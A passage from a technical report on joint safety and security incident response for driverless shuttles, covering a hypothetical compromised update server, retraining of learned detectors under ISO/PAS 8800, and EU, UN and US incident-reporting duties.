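- There is no separate step for preparing beforehand or for reviewing the incident afterwards.

For a shuttle, the most serious problem is the standard's starting point. A report of odd braking describes a symptom, and nobody yet knows of a vulnerability that could explain it. A company that followed the standard's order literally would look for the vulnerability before responding to the attack.

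This criticism comes from comparing documents, and Grimm and colleagues note that carmakers have less experience with incidents than with threat analysis. The comparison therefore shows what the standard lacks, but not how often those gaps have delayed a response.

### Separate handling of incidents and vulnerabilities

Grimm and colleagues propose separate processes for handling vulnerabilities and incidents. Vulnerability handling starts if triage finds a weakness in the product, and incident handling starts at once if triage finds that something has happened in a vehicle. Each process can trigger the other, and both can run in parallel. Grimm and colleagues would also define an incident as an event that violates product cybersecurity, product safety or the company's security policy.

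Grimm develops this process for a vehicle security operations centre, the team that watches a carmaker's fleet for attacks. Before an incident, the centre collects contact details for internal experts, arranges access to the exact software versions in each vehicle, and sets rules for keeping evidence and criteria for escalation. During the incident, analysts try to understand the event well enough to respond, and can leave the root cause until later.

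The centre closes a case when staff have verified that an update fixed the problem, when the remaining risk is low enough, or when the event turns out not to be an incident. Someone has to judge what "low enough" means, and this should be a safety engineer if the remaining risk is a collision.

After closing the incident, staff look for the root cause, measure how long each step took and correct the TARA. If the attack followed a path already in the TARA, they may need to raise that path's feasibility rating. If the path is not in the TARA, the original analysis overlooked a threat.

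### Responses that the authority approves in advance

Developing an update can take months, and changes to safety-critical functions need new approval. Grimm therefore proposes that manufacturers build, test and get approval for a set of emergency responses during development. The operations centre can then activate them over the air within minutes.

| Purpose | Examples from Grimm | Possible use on the shuttle |
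|---|---|---|
| Containment | Cut one connection, stop a service, trigger a limp mode | Limit the speed to 15 km/h |
| Eradication | Restart a controller, switch back to stored software | Restore the earlier detector |
| Observation | Log more detail, make alarms more sensitive | Save more camera images |
| Recovery | Install an update, issue new certificates | Install a repaired detector |

Recovery is mostly outside the scheme, because new software needs its own approval.

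Each order has a start and an end time, so a shuttle that cuts all its outside connections can reconnect at a set hour instead of remaining unreachable. If the intruder still controls the server at that hour, reconnecting reopens the intruder's route to the shuttle. Setting the end time is therefore a security decision that also affects safety, because an early end can expose the shuttle to the intruder and a late one keeps it unreachable for longer.

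Grimm built a prototype around an adaptive headlight system, using a 1:14 scale truck and two simulated vehicles. This is enough to demonstrate the mechanism, but it leaves open questions that arise with a bus full of passengers. Restarting a brake controller, for example, is harmless in a depot but dangerous at 30 km/h, so safety engineers would have to test every response in every driving situation in which the centre might order it.

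### Guidance from NIST and on AI in operational technology

The 2012 NIST guide divides incident response into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. In April 2025, NIST replaced it with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, which has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The first three cover preparation, and lessons from an incident feed back into all six while it is still going on. This suits a fleet operator, which may need to act the next morning on something it learned on the first evening.

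In December 2025 the US cyber security agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as the machinery in a plant. The guidance calls for human oversight and failsafe mechanisms around AI and advises against letting large language models make safety decisions.

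The two documents complement each other. NIST covers incident response more fully but writes for all organisations, including those whose computers can't injure anyone. The guidance on operational technology starts from the physical process but gives principles, not a detailed procedure for responding to an attack. Both are voluntary, and a company that uses them still has to decide where a safety engineer's approval is necessary.

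### One process for both teams

The table combines these proposals into a process for the shuttle operator and manufacturer. No standard prescribes this division of work.

| Step | Who leads | What others supply | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Control room | Both teams define which reports require a call | Time, vehicle, software version, what people saw |
| Safety triage | Safety engineer on duty | Security lists recent alerts, logins and updates | Worst plausible harm, known facts, time of next decision |
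| Containment | Safety for vehicles, security for servers and networks | Each checks the other's order for side effects | Orders given, by whom, and whether vehicles obeyed |
| Investigation | Security | Safety replays sensor data and checks hardware | Evidence for and against each cause |
| Repair | Developers of the affected part | Security closes the entry route, safety identifies affected functions | Change request and impact analysis |
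| Revalidation | Safety | Security attacks the repaired system | Test results for the exact software version |
| Restart | Operator's incident manager | Both teams must approve | Approvals, restrictions, conditions for stopping again |

Intake works best when safety and security reports go into a single queue. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), ISO/TS 5083 treats field monitoring and cybersecurity monitoring separately. The paper's framework combines them into one activity. Otherwise, an odd braking report would normally go to one team and an odd login to another, and neither may look alarming until somebody sees both.

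Either the safety or the security duty engineer should be able to order a stop alone, because someone could die while they wait for agreement. A restart should require both teams to agree, since each may know of a danger that the other cannot see. The operator and manufacturer also have to agree in their contract who will manage incidents, before one occurs.

### A compromised update server

Suppose an intruder has broken into the manufacturer's update server. The shuttles accept only signed detector files, and the signing key is on another computer. The intruder replaces a new detector file with an altered one just before the server sends it for signing. The signing computer signs whatever it receives, so the altered file has a valid signature. Overnight, 12 of the operator's 41 shuttles install it as the first stage of a rollout. The altered detector recognises some pedestrians too late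 and misses others. The times and numbers below are illustrative.

| Time | What people learn | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 16:10 | Shuttle 17 brakes late and hard for a pedestrian | The control room takes it out of service |
| 16:25 | Shuttle 31 does the same, and both have the new detector | The control room calls both duty engineers |
| 16:35 | The cause is unknown, but the harm could be fatal | Safety stops the 12 updated shuttles and limits the other 29 to 15 km/h |
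| 17:00 | The detector's hash differs from the approved one | Security declares an incident and blocks all updates |
| 17:20 | The server could have altered the radar brakes too | Safety and security agree to park the other 29 in stages |
| Friday night | Server logs show that the intruder arrived nine days earlier | Investigators copy memory and logs before any restart |
| Saturday | Except for the 12 detectors, all safety-related software matches records kept off the server | The manufacturer will restore the previous detector |
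| Sunday and Monday | The restored shuttles pass their tests | Both teams approve a limited restart |
| Tuesday | Eight shuttles drive at 15 km/h with an attendant | The operator adds more each day |
| Following Monday | No unexplained braking in six days | All 41 return to 30 km/h with the previous detector |

On Saturday, technicians read the files through a direct connection to the memory, because a compromised computer could report a false hash. They choose the previous detector over a clean copy of the new one because the intruder was already in the network when the manufacturer finished the new one. Nobody can yet rule out that the intruder also changed the new detector's training data or test results.

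#### Stop now or observe?

At 17:00 the security team might want to leave things as they are for a few hours, because an intruder who suspects nothing may reveal other compromised computers. But if each of the 12 altered shuttles meets 60 pedestrians an hour, the detector fails for one pedestrian in 50, and one failure in 100 ends in a collision, there would be 0.14 collisions an hour, or about one every seven hours. Two hours of observation would carry a risk of about one in four of hitting somebody.

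The security team can still observe the server while the shuttles are parked. The intruder may notice that the shuttles have stopped, so the investigators may learn less. Passengers and pedestrians should not be put at risk by keeping the shuttles running to prevent this.

#### Isolate the shuttles or keep the telemetry?

Cutting every radio link would stop further commands from the intruder, but the control room could no longer see the shuttles or talk to passengers. The operator can avoid this if the shuttles already had separate connections for updates and telemetry before the attack, because staff can then block the update connection and keep telemetry running.

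Isolating a server can also trigger an overlooked safety rule. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives example requirements for a component that checks whether a vehicle is inside its permitted area. One requires the vehicle to fetch new map data from a central server at least every 24 hours. If it doesn't, it may drive fully autonomously only if a suitable offline map is available. If the shuttles had such a rule, blocking the server on Friday afternoon could keep even healthy ones parked on Saturday. The safety team should know about such rules before it agrees to the block.

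#### Patch tonight or revalidate?

The flaw that let the intruder into the server needs a patch that night, and the patch changes nothing in the shuttles. The signing computer also needs a new check that compares each file with the approved version. A new detector should not be rushed, because a hurried repair could make it miss pedestrians for reasons unrelated to the attack. While the shuttles are parked, waiting is inconvenient and costs money, but it does not endanger anyone in front of them.

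Before Tuesday's restart, the security team must confirm that the intruder's route is closed and that every safety-related file matches an independent record. The safety team must confirm that the restored shuttles brake in time and that their fallbacks work, but neither team needs to know who the intruder was.

### Safety change control after a security fix

A security fix changes a machine that has already been shown to be safe. Both ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 require an impact analysis, in which engineers work out what a change could affect before they make it. Afterwards, they run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether the change broke anything that used to work. At SIL 3 and 4, IEC 61508 highly recommends either regression validation or revalidating the complete system after a software change.

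| Change after the incident | What it could affect | What engineers test |
|---|---|---|
| New check before signing | Nothing in the vehicle | Whether an altered file can still get a signature |
| New certificate in each shuttle | Genuine updates and remote stop orders | Whether the shuttle still accepts both |
| Previous detector restored | Newer software that works with it | The detector's earlier tests, with today's camera software |
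| Camera can no longer cancel a radar stop | Standing passengers, traffic behind | Braking on routes with manhole covers |
| Retrained detector | Potentially every detection | All its requirements again |

A mistake in the certificate could make a shuttle reject a stop command, even though the certificate contains no driving software. The security team therefore shouldn't decide alone which changes are relevant to safety.

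Parts without an ASIL need the same attention. Abbaspour and colleagues examine a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If its perception software mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, the car offers the feature where it is unsafe. In their hazard analysis, they rated this event only "QM", partly because the driver remains responsible, and ISO 26262 requires no safety measures for that rating. But when they analysed the event under ISO 21448, they found that it could cause severe injuries and needed further assessment. A company that exempts all patches to QM parts from safety review would miss such cases.

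UN Regulation No. 156 adds binding rules for software updates. A manufacturer needs a certified software update management system. Before each release, it must assess and record whether the update affects a type-approved system or safe driving. If the update changes approved characteristics, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority before releasing it. The regulation also requires updates to be protected against manipulation before delivery, the point where the shuttle manufacturer's process failed. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

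Audits are the main check on these processes. The Vehicle Certification Agency examines the management system and interviews the people involved. It names ISO 24089, on software update engineering, as the closest standard. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types in stages since July 2022. Since 7 July 2026 it has also applied to new complete vehicles whose manufacturers use software to change approved characteristics after registration.

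### The 2015 Jeep Cherokee recall

The best-known case of a security flaw repaired through a safety recall predates these rules. In July 2015 the magazine Wired published a demonstration in which the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over functions of a Jeep Cherokee, including its transmission, from miles away while it was on a motorway. They got in through the car's entertainment system, which accepted connections over the Sprint mobile network.

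Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, had known about the research for months and had released a software patch on 16 July, five days before the article. Owners had to install it from a USB stick or have a dealer do it. On 23 July, Sprint's network began to block the connections the attack needed. The next day, Fiat Chrysler announced a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States but maintained that it had found no defect.

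Each measure did something the others could not. The network block protected cars whose owners had done nothing, but only against attacks through that network. The patch closed the opening in the car itself. The recall required the manufacturer to notify every owner and repair the cars for free, under the safety regulator's supervision. Eight days after the voluntary patch, the same flaw had become a public safety matter, although nobody had reported an injury from it.

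The repair was also narrow, closing only the remote route into the car. In 2016 Miller and Valasek showed that a laptop plugged directly into a patched Jeep could still interfere with its steering at speed, because the car's internal network still accepted false commands. A recall for an attack therefore needs to state clearly which attack paths the remedy removes.

### Why a learned component is harder to repair

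Fiat Chrysler could fix a vulnerability without changing the rest of the car's software. Developers cannot make such an isolated repair to a neural network. If a detector misses people near a certain printed pattern, developers add pictures of that pattern to the training data and retrain the network. This can change many of the parameters that also help it recognise cyclists and children.

According to clause 9.2.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, as reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards, nobody can test separately how added training data affects each risk. The retest therefore has to extend well beyond the weakness that prompted the repair.

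Retraining can do more harm than good, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose it reduces the share of people the system misses near the pattern from 60% to 5%, but raises the share of children it misses in daylight from 0.1% to 0.3%. Suppose also that among a million pedestrians, one is near such a pattern and 100,000 are children.

| Missed per million pedestrians | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
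| People near the pattern | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Children in daylight | 100 | 300 |

The repair prevents less than one miss and causes 200 new ones. That changes if an attacker puts the pattern up beside a crossing that 5,000 people use every day, because the old detector would then miss 3,000 of them. Safety engineers therefore need the security team to tell them whether anyone is using the pattern before they can choose between the two detectors.

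Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows what a detector may have to prove again. The example is a model that recognises stop signs:

- It must detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of the camera frames.
- Where there is no sign, it must avoid a false detection with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

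False detections are on the list because they can make the car stop suddenly and cause a rear-end collision. At 20 frames a second, an error rate of 1% means one false frame every five seconds on average, so downstream software has to check for agreement between frames. A retrained model might make no more errors than before but make them closer together. It would then pass the single-frame test and still make the car stop for no reason. Engineers therefore have to retest the whole braking function as well as the model.

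To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. Showing this separately for 20 conditions, such as rain, darkness or child pedestrians, takes 60,000 encounters. Even a detector ten times better than required has only about a one in 400 chance of getting through all 60,000 without a miss, so the engineers need a larger test that allows a few misses.

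Computers can do much of this quickly. 60,000 recorded encounters of five seconds each last 83 hours in total, and 20 processors can replay them in about four hours. According to TR 5469, simulation also lets engineers add a newly discovered hazard and repeat the tests with little delay. But they first have to validate the simulation tools, and some effects, such as hardware delays, are difficult to simulate. Collecting new pictures, testing on a track and obtaining approval usually take longer than the computing.

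### Retraining and redeployment under ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 14.8 of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers how to evaluate the risk from learned components already on the road, choose countermeasures, and then retrain, revalidate, reapprove and redeploy the components (14.8.3). According to Abbaspour and colleagues, any modified AI system needs reapproval before it goes back into operation. There is no exemption for small changes, which makes sense because a small change in the data can have effects elsewhere.

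For the shuttle, the four activities in 14.8.3 might look like this:

1. **Retraining.** Developers start from data that existed before the break-in and add pictures for the weakness. TR 5469 also advises checking both training and test data for malicious changes, because someone who altered both could hide the damage.
2. **Revalidation.** Engineers add the recorded incidents to the test scenarios, as TR 5469 suggests. They keep those recordings out of the training data, or the detector could pass by having learned the answers.
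3. **Reapproval.** A safety engineer who did not train the model reviews the assurance argument. The manufacturer separately determines whether the approval authority has to agree.
4. **Redeployment.** A few shuttles get the new detector first, with the old one stored on board. The control room compares their braking with the rest of the fleet before the next group follows.

Waiting for all this would keep the fleet parked for weeks, so the operator needs something quicker in the meantime.

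Rollback is the natural choice when someone has replaced a good model with a bad one, because engineers have already validated the earlier version. Grimm includes switching back to stored software among the responses an authority could approve in advance. Rollback does not help against a printed pattern, because the earlier detector probably has the same weakness. Rollback can also bring back a flaw that the update had corrected.

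A filter in front of the detector can remove some misleading details, for example by compressing the image. TR 5469 describes such filters as effective but not sufficient in all circumstances. It advises testing them with expectation over transformation, a method of designing attacks to survive the filter. The filter also changes every ordinary image the detector receives, so adding one requires much of the same retesting as a new model.

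The operator can narrow the operating domain without changing the model, for example by avoiding the street where the pattern appeared, running only in daylight or limiting speed to 15 km/h. Most of the existing safety evidence remains valid, because the shuttle now faces only some of the situations engineers have already tested. The main weakness of this approach is that the pattern can appear on another street. The shuttle must also reliably detect whether it is inside the permitted area, the function that failed in Abbaspour and colleagues' motorway example.

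If a learned component is too uncertain even for restricted use, a plant can run on fixed settings while engineers retrain the component. A shuttle has no such substitute for its detector, so it has to stay in the depot until it has a usable detector.

### More flaws than anyone can revalidate one by one

Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, or more than 300 a day. That is over twice the total for 2025. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, a share that has hardly changed.

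If one in 1,000 of these flaws affected the shuttle's software, the manufacturer would have had about 100 to deal with so far this year, or two a week. If revalidating the vehicle takes three weeks, the manufacturer cannot revalidate it for every flaw. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) calls this conflict between quick patches and validated safety the "patch velocity versus certification" dilemma.

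At the average rate of exploitation, attackers would use only one or two of the 100 flaws. The manufacturer can contain those at once and fix the others in a scheduled release that it validates as a whole. The risk is that an attacker could start using any of the remaining flaws at any time. The average rate may also be wrong for shuttles, and it excludes flaws that only attackers know about.

Good separation between systems inside the vehicle reduces the work more reliably. If the passenger display cannot send anything to the brakes, engineers can patch it without reopening the safety case for braking. They cannot skip that step when they patch the computer that runs the detector. Process plants have the same problem but may wait longer for a fix, because some can install and test new software in a shutdown controller only during planned stops, which may be years apart. Until then, they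 depend on network barriers and on keeping the controller locked against reprogramming.

### How well do the teams work together?

The available interviews give reason for doubt, but they concern related questions rather than this one. For *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) conducted 12 interviews with practitioners and researchers about ISO/PAS 8800, then six more to evaluate their proposals. Some interviewees knew the document, but companies largely lacked formal procedures for following it. Difficulties arose throughout development, and one theme in the interviews was that the burden of verification leads to shortcuts.

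They also point out that collecting new data, retraining the model and re-verifying it takes far more time and money than rewriting code. A team that already takes shortcuts in normal development will be under more pressure to take them while 41 shuttles are standing still.

The Fraunhofer AISEC interviews at six carmakers, described earlier, found patchy coordination among security divisions. Neither study observed safety and security engineers handling an incident together, so neither can show how long the two groups take to warn each other or how often they disagree about a restart.

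An operator can measure this in an exercise. The organisers could load a harmlessly altered detector onto one shuttle on a closed track without telling either team. Exponent recommends tracking the average time to detect a problem, patch it and validate its effect on safety. In a joint exercise, the time between the security team's first suspicion and its call to the safety engineer is more revealing. The organisers should also ask for a restart while one altered file is still on the shuttle, and see whether anyone refuses.

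## What must be reported, to whom and by when?

The manufacturer may have to report an incident to outside authorities while its safety and security teams are still investigating. Safety laws mostly require a report when someone is hurt or a product proves dangerous, and security laws when an attacker breaks in or exploits a weakness. An event that meets both conditions requires separate reports, with different recipients and deadlines. Some events meet neither condition, such as when a printed pattern hides a pedestrian from a vehicle's AI but the pedestrian jumps aside in time.

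### Road vehicles under UN and EU rules

UN Regulation No. 155, which requires manufacturers to manage cyber risk, allows the most time for reporting. A manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring to the approval authority or its testing body at least once a year, "or more frequently if relevant". The regulation does not define "relevant", so an attack just after one report could go unreported for almost a year. The report covers new attacks and confirms that existing protections still work. If the reporting or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the manufacturer's certificate.

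UNECE's annex to the regulation lists interference with sensors as a threat, so false laser echoes belong in the report. It is less clear whether a printed pattern belongs there, because the regulation defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a pattern doesn't alter any component.

Driverless vehicles such as the shuttle have a second, faster duty in the EU. The European Commission's 2022 regulation sets three deadlines:

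- **Without delay:** a collision during automated driving in which someone needs medical help, an airbag inflates or the damage exceeds a threshold.
- **Within one month:** certain problems that the manufacturer has to remedy, such as driving outside the permitted conditions, failing to reach a minimal risk condition, or a newly discovered scenario with an unreasonable risk.
- **Every year:** everything on the regulation's list, as totals per hour or kilometre.

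The first two kinds of report go to approval authorities, market surveillance authorities (which check products already on sale) and the Commission. The yearly report goes to the authority that granted the approval. Cybersecurity events and tampering are listed only in the yearly category, so if an intruder alters a detector without causing a crash, that alone does not require a prompt report. An amendment has been in force since 24 March 2026, but Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) describes it mainly as a change for automated parking.

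UN Regulation No. 185 will add its own requirements for monitoring and reporting on vehicles in service, but not before the end of January 2027. The matching draft global regulation requires reports of "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Draft guidance on both regulations, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes report templates and thresholds.

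A July 2026 revision of that guidance counts a fallback as failed if the vehicle does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. The revision removes wording about where the vehicle stops, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group postponed the question of stopping places that contribute to a later collision. The gap SAE pointed out therefore remains for vehicles that complete a stop in an unsafe place.

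### The proposal to report any threat to a control computer

The draft guidance also describes which cyber incidents a manufacturer should report. One entry was "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" (an ECU, or electronic control unit, is one of the vehicle's control computers). According to GlobalAutoRegs, a 2026 proposal would replace this with "Any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU". It would also delete the entry "ADS control channel manipulated" and state that reporting must align with UN Regulation No. 155 where it applies.

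Under the new wording, some reports would be due before a break-in. When the tool for opening the shuttle's diagnostic socket appeared online, nobody had yet used it on a shuttle, so the manufacturer had nothing to report under the old wording. The new wording would make the tool reportable as a threat to the brake controller, and the authority could then warn other manufacturers with the same socket.

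UN Regulation No. 155 defines a threat as any potential cause of an unwanted incident. A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) can list dozens of these. Read literally, the regulation would require the manufacturer to report them all, including those it dealt with years ago, and the authority might then overlook an important one. A printed pattern that misleads the model fits neither wording well, because the control computer still works correctly.

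The proposal has not been formally adopted. The July 2026 session accepted numerous changes to the guidance, including some on reporting, but the summary on GlobalAutoRegs does not list this one. The revised guidance went to the UN's vehicle forum in November as an informal document. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Even if adopted, the guidance would only explain the regulation and could not add obligations.

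### Crashes and recalls in the United States

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance, which a driver must supervise. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, they have five days to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or involves a pedestrian. Less serious crashes of automated vehicles go into a monthly report. The duty to report depends on whether the system was in use shortly before the crash, regardless of why it failed. The order therefore covers an attack that misleads a model if it leads to a qualifying crash, but not if no crash occurs.

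These reports have limits as evidence. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that early information may be incomplete or unverified and that several reports can describe the same incident. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 because its reports on the October 2023 crash left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

A manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety-related defect, even if nobody has been hurt. The five days start only when the manufacturer makes that determination, so a slow investigation can delay the report. A detector that any passer-by can fool might count as a safety-related defect, but no rule states how easy it must be to fool.

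### The Cyber Resilience Act and its exclusions

Makers of connected products have had a much shorter deadline in the EU since reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including many industrial robots and plant controllers. The reporting duty also applies to products already on the market, while most of the act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027.

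The two kinds of reportable event are actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. The law firm Freshfields explains that a vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. An incident is severe if it affects or could affect the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could introduce malicious code.

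In both cases the manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the vulnerability or incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. According to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within one month of the 72-hour notification. The reports go through a single platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency.

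A researcher's demonstration does not start the reporting period, because the researcher is not a malicious actor. Holding a deceptive sign in front of a warehouse robot to make it hit a worker might start it. The person holding the sign has exploited a weakness in the robot, but the manufacturer could argue that nobody entered the system.

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes type-approved vehicles and the parts made for them. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (Medam, 2026) sorted 75 vehicle-related products by the rules that apply to them. The act covered 47 of them and the rules for vehicles covered 11. Another three were neither covered by the act nor required to have approval under UN Regulation No. 155. For most of the rest, there was too little public information to decide.

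These numbers depend on an unsettled legal question. UN Regulation No. 10, on electromagnetic interference, lets makers have add-on electronics approved as vehicle components. If a dashcam or tracker counts as a component merely because it could be approved as one, another 22 products fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and neither set of rules covers 25 of the 75.

A covered product can also endanger a vehicle without the carmaker hearing about it. The MiCODUS MV720, a GPS tracker that owners fit to their cars, can cut the fuel supply remotely. In 2022 a US advisory listed five vulnerabilities in it, including a hard-coded master password. If an attacker exploited one today, the tracker's maker would have to inform a CSIRT, ENISA and affected users, but not the carmaker. Medam found no provision that obliges an independent maker to tell the carmaker, so a contract is the only defined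 way for information to pass in both directions between them.

### NIS2 and critical infrastructure

The EU's NIS2 directive places duties on organisations rather than products. Those it covers include medium-sized and large vehicle manufacturers and many energy, water and chemical companies. After a significant incident, they must send their CSIRT or national authority an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within one month of the notification. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others.

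NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or the services of a network or information system. An intruder in an update server clearly qualifies, but a pattern on a wall probably does not. A company may report a near miss voluntarily. The directive depends on national laws, which some countries are late in passing. According to Medam, the Commission took four member states, including France and Spain, to the EU's Court of Justice in July 2026 because they had not confirmed that their laws fully implement the directive.

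The US counterpart, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, gives covered companies 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule and then aimed for May 2026, so a plant operator should check the rule's status before relying on these reporting limits.

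### The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and mainly concerns design. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in that software. A log of interventions and safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload.

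The regulation sets no 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but a manufacturer must inform the national authorities immediately if it has reason to believe that a machine does not comply and endangers people. A robot could meet that condition without any intrusion, for example if a printed pattern causes its person detector to fail.

Under the AI Act, harm triggers the duty to report. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Incidents that lead indirectly to death or serious injury are included, so an attack that misled the model could count.

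This duty does not apply directly to vehicles, because the act leaves them to type-approval law. For AI in other regulated products, the 2024 text sets a start date of 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it until 2 August 2028 at the latest. Negotiators also discussed how far the act should apply directly to machinery, so a robot manufacturer needs to consult the amended text.

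### The duties compared

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does an attack that only misleads a model count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Results of monitoring, including new attacks | At least yearly | Approval authority or its testing body | Yes for false sensor signals, unclear for a printed pattern |
| UN Regulation No. 185, not yet in force | Critical and significant occurrences | None before the end of January 2027 | Authorities, once in force | Probably, if it leads to such an occurrence |
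| EU rules for driverless vehicles | Collisions, listed safety problems, cyber events | Without delay, one month or yearly | Approval and market surveillance authorities, Commission | Yes after a serious collision, otherwise often only in yearly totals |
| US crash-reporting order | Qualifying crash | Five days or monthly | NHTSA | Only if there is a crash |
| US recall rules | Safety-related defect | Five working days after the determination | NHTSA | Yes, if the weakness is a defect |
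| Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, final report | CSIRT and ENISA | Arguable, and vehicles are excluded |
| NIS2 | Significant incident at a covered organisation | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | CSIRT or national authority | Probably not |
| Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Non-compliant machine that endangers people | Immediately | National authorities | Yes, if it reveals such a danger |
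| AI Act, from 2027 or 2028 for products | Death, serious injury or other serious harm | 15, 10 or 2 days | Market surveillance authority | Yes, if the harm occurs |
| US critical infrastructure act, once the rule applies | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours | CISA | Probably not |

### The shuttle incident, reported twice or not at all

Suppose the compromised update server belongs to a large manufacturer in an EU country that has put NIS2 into national law. The security team declares an incident at 17:00 on Friday, when it finds that the detector's hash is wrong. The early warning is due by 17:00 on Saturday and the notification by 17:00 on Monday, the day before the limited restart. The authority responsible for the shuttle's safety may learn of it much later. The table shows how small changes to the incident alter the result.

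| Event | Prompt reports | Slower reports |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder alters 12 detectors, nobody is hurt | NIS2 | Yearly under both vehicle rules, or within a month if the manufacturer finds a new unreasonable risk |
| The same, and a pedestrian needs medical help | NIS2, and the driverless-vehicle rules without delay | Yearly cyber report under UN Regulation No. 155 |
| The intruder also misuses the server's door-unlocking function for the passenger app | NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, each within 24 hours | As in the first row |
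| A printed pattern hides a pedestrian, who jumps aside | None | At most part of a yearly total |

The third row has two reports because one server supports both the app and the vehicle. Medam infers that server functions the app calls directly are part of the app, which is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, while functions that serve only the vehicle are not. The manufacturer would therefore describe the same intruder in two reports on the same Saturday. If the shuttles ran in the United States, the event in the first row would not require a crash report, but the manufacturer might still have to report a defect.

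The fourth row is the more serious gap, because the pattern stays on the wall and the next pedestrian may not jump out of the way. The manufacturer may not know about the near miss. A Commission paper of October 2026 proposes near misses as early indicators of safety. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, in tests on recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a shuttle that computes distances from its camera will record an empty road if the pattern hides a pedestrian from the camera. The manufacturer could then learn of the near miss only from the radar, a passenger or the pedestrian.

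Medam suggests a partial remedy for products outside the Cyber Resilience Act. A company with evidence of malicious exploitation would apply the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines internally, and take the case to a CSIRT if the product's maker had not responded by the 72-hour deadline. The shuttle manufacturer could apply the same deadlines to any near miss in which it suspects a deliberate pattern.

### One report or several?

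A single report would save time on that Saturday, when the same few engineers are checking 41 shuttles, preserving evidence and filling in forms. It would also let one authority see that a late-braking shuttle and an odd server login are part of the same incident, and it would make duplicates easier to remove from statistics. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, for incident reports under NIS2, the data protection rules and several other laws. That would reduce the number of portals, but each law would keep its own definitions, and the proposal did not cover reports under vehicle type approval.

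One argument against a common deadline is that the recipients need different information. A vehicle authority needs braking data and the number of vehicles affected to judge whether the shuttles may drive. A CSIRT needs to know the intruder's methods to warn other possible victims. A 24-hour deadline may be too short for the authority's report, because the safety engineers may know only that something is wrong, while a one-month deadline could let the intruder reach other companies before the CSIRT can warn them.

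Sharing details of an unpatched weakness widely is also dangerous. Dozens of security experts warned about this in a 2023 open letter, while the Cyber Resilience Act was being negotiated. If a report went to 27 national teams and ENISA, and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it before the fix was ready, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁸, or about 25%. A leak could let attackers disable a shuttle's brakes.

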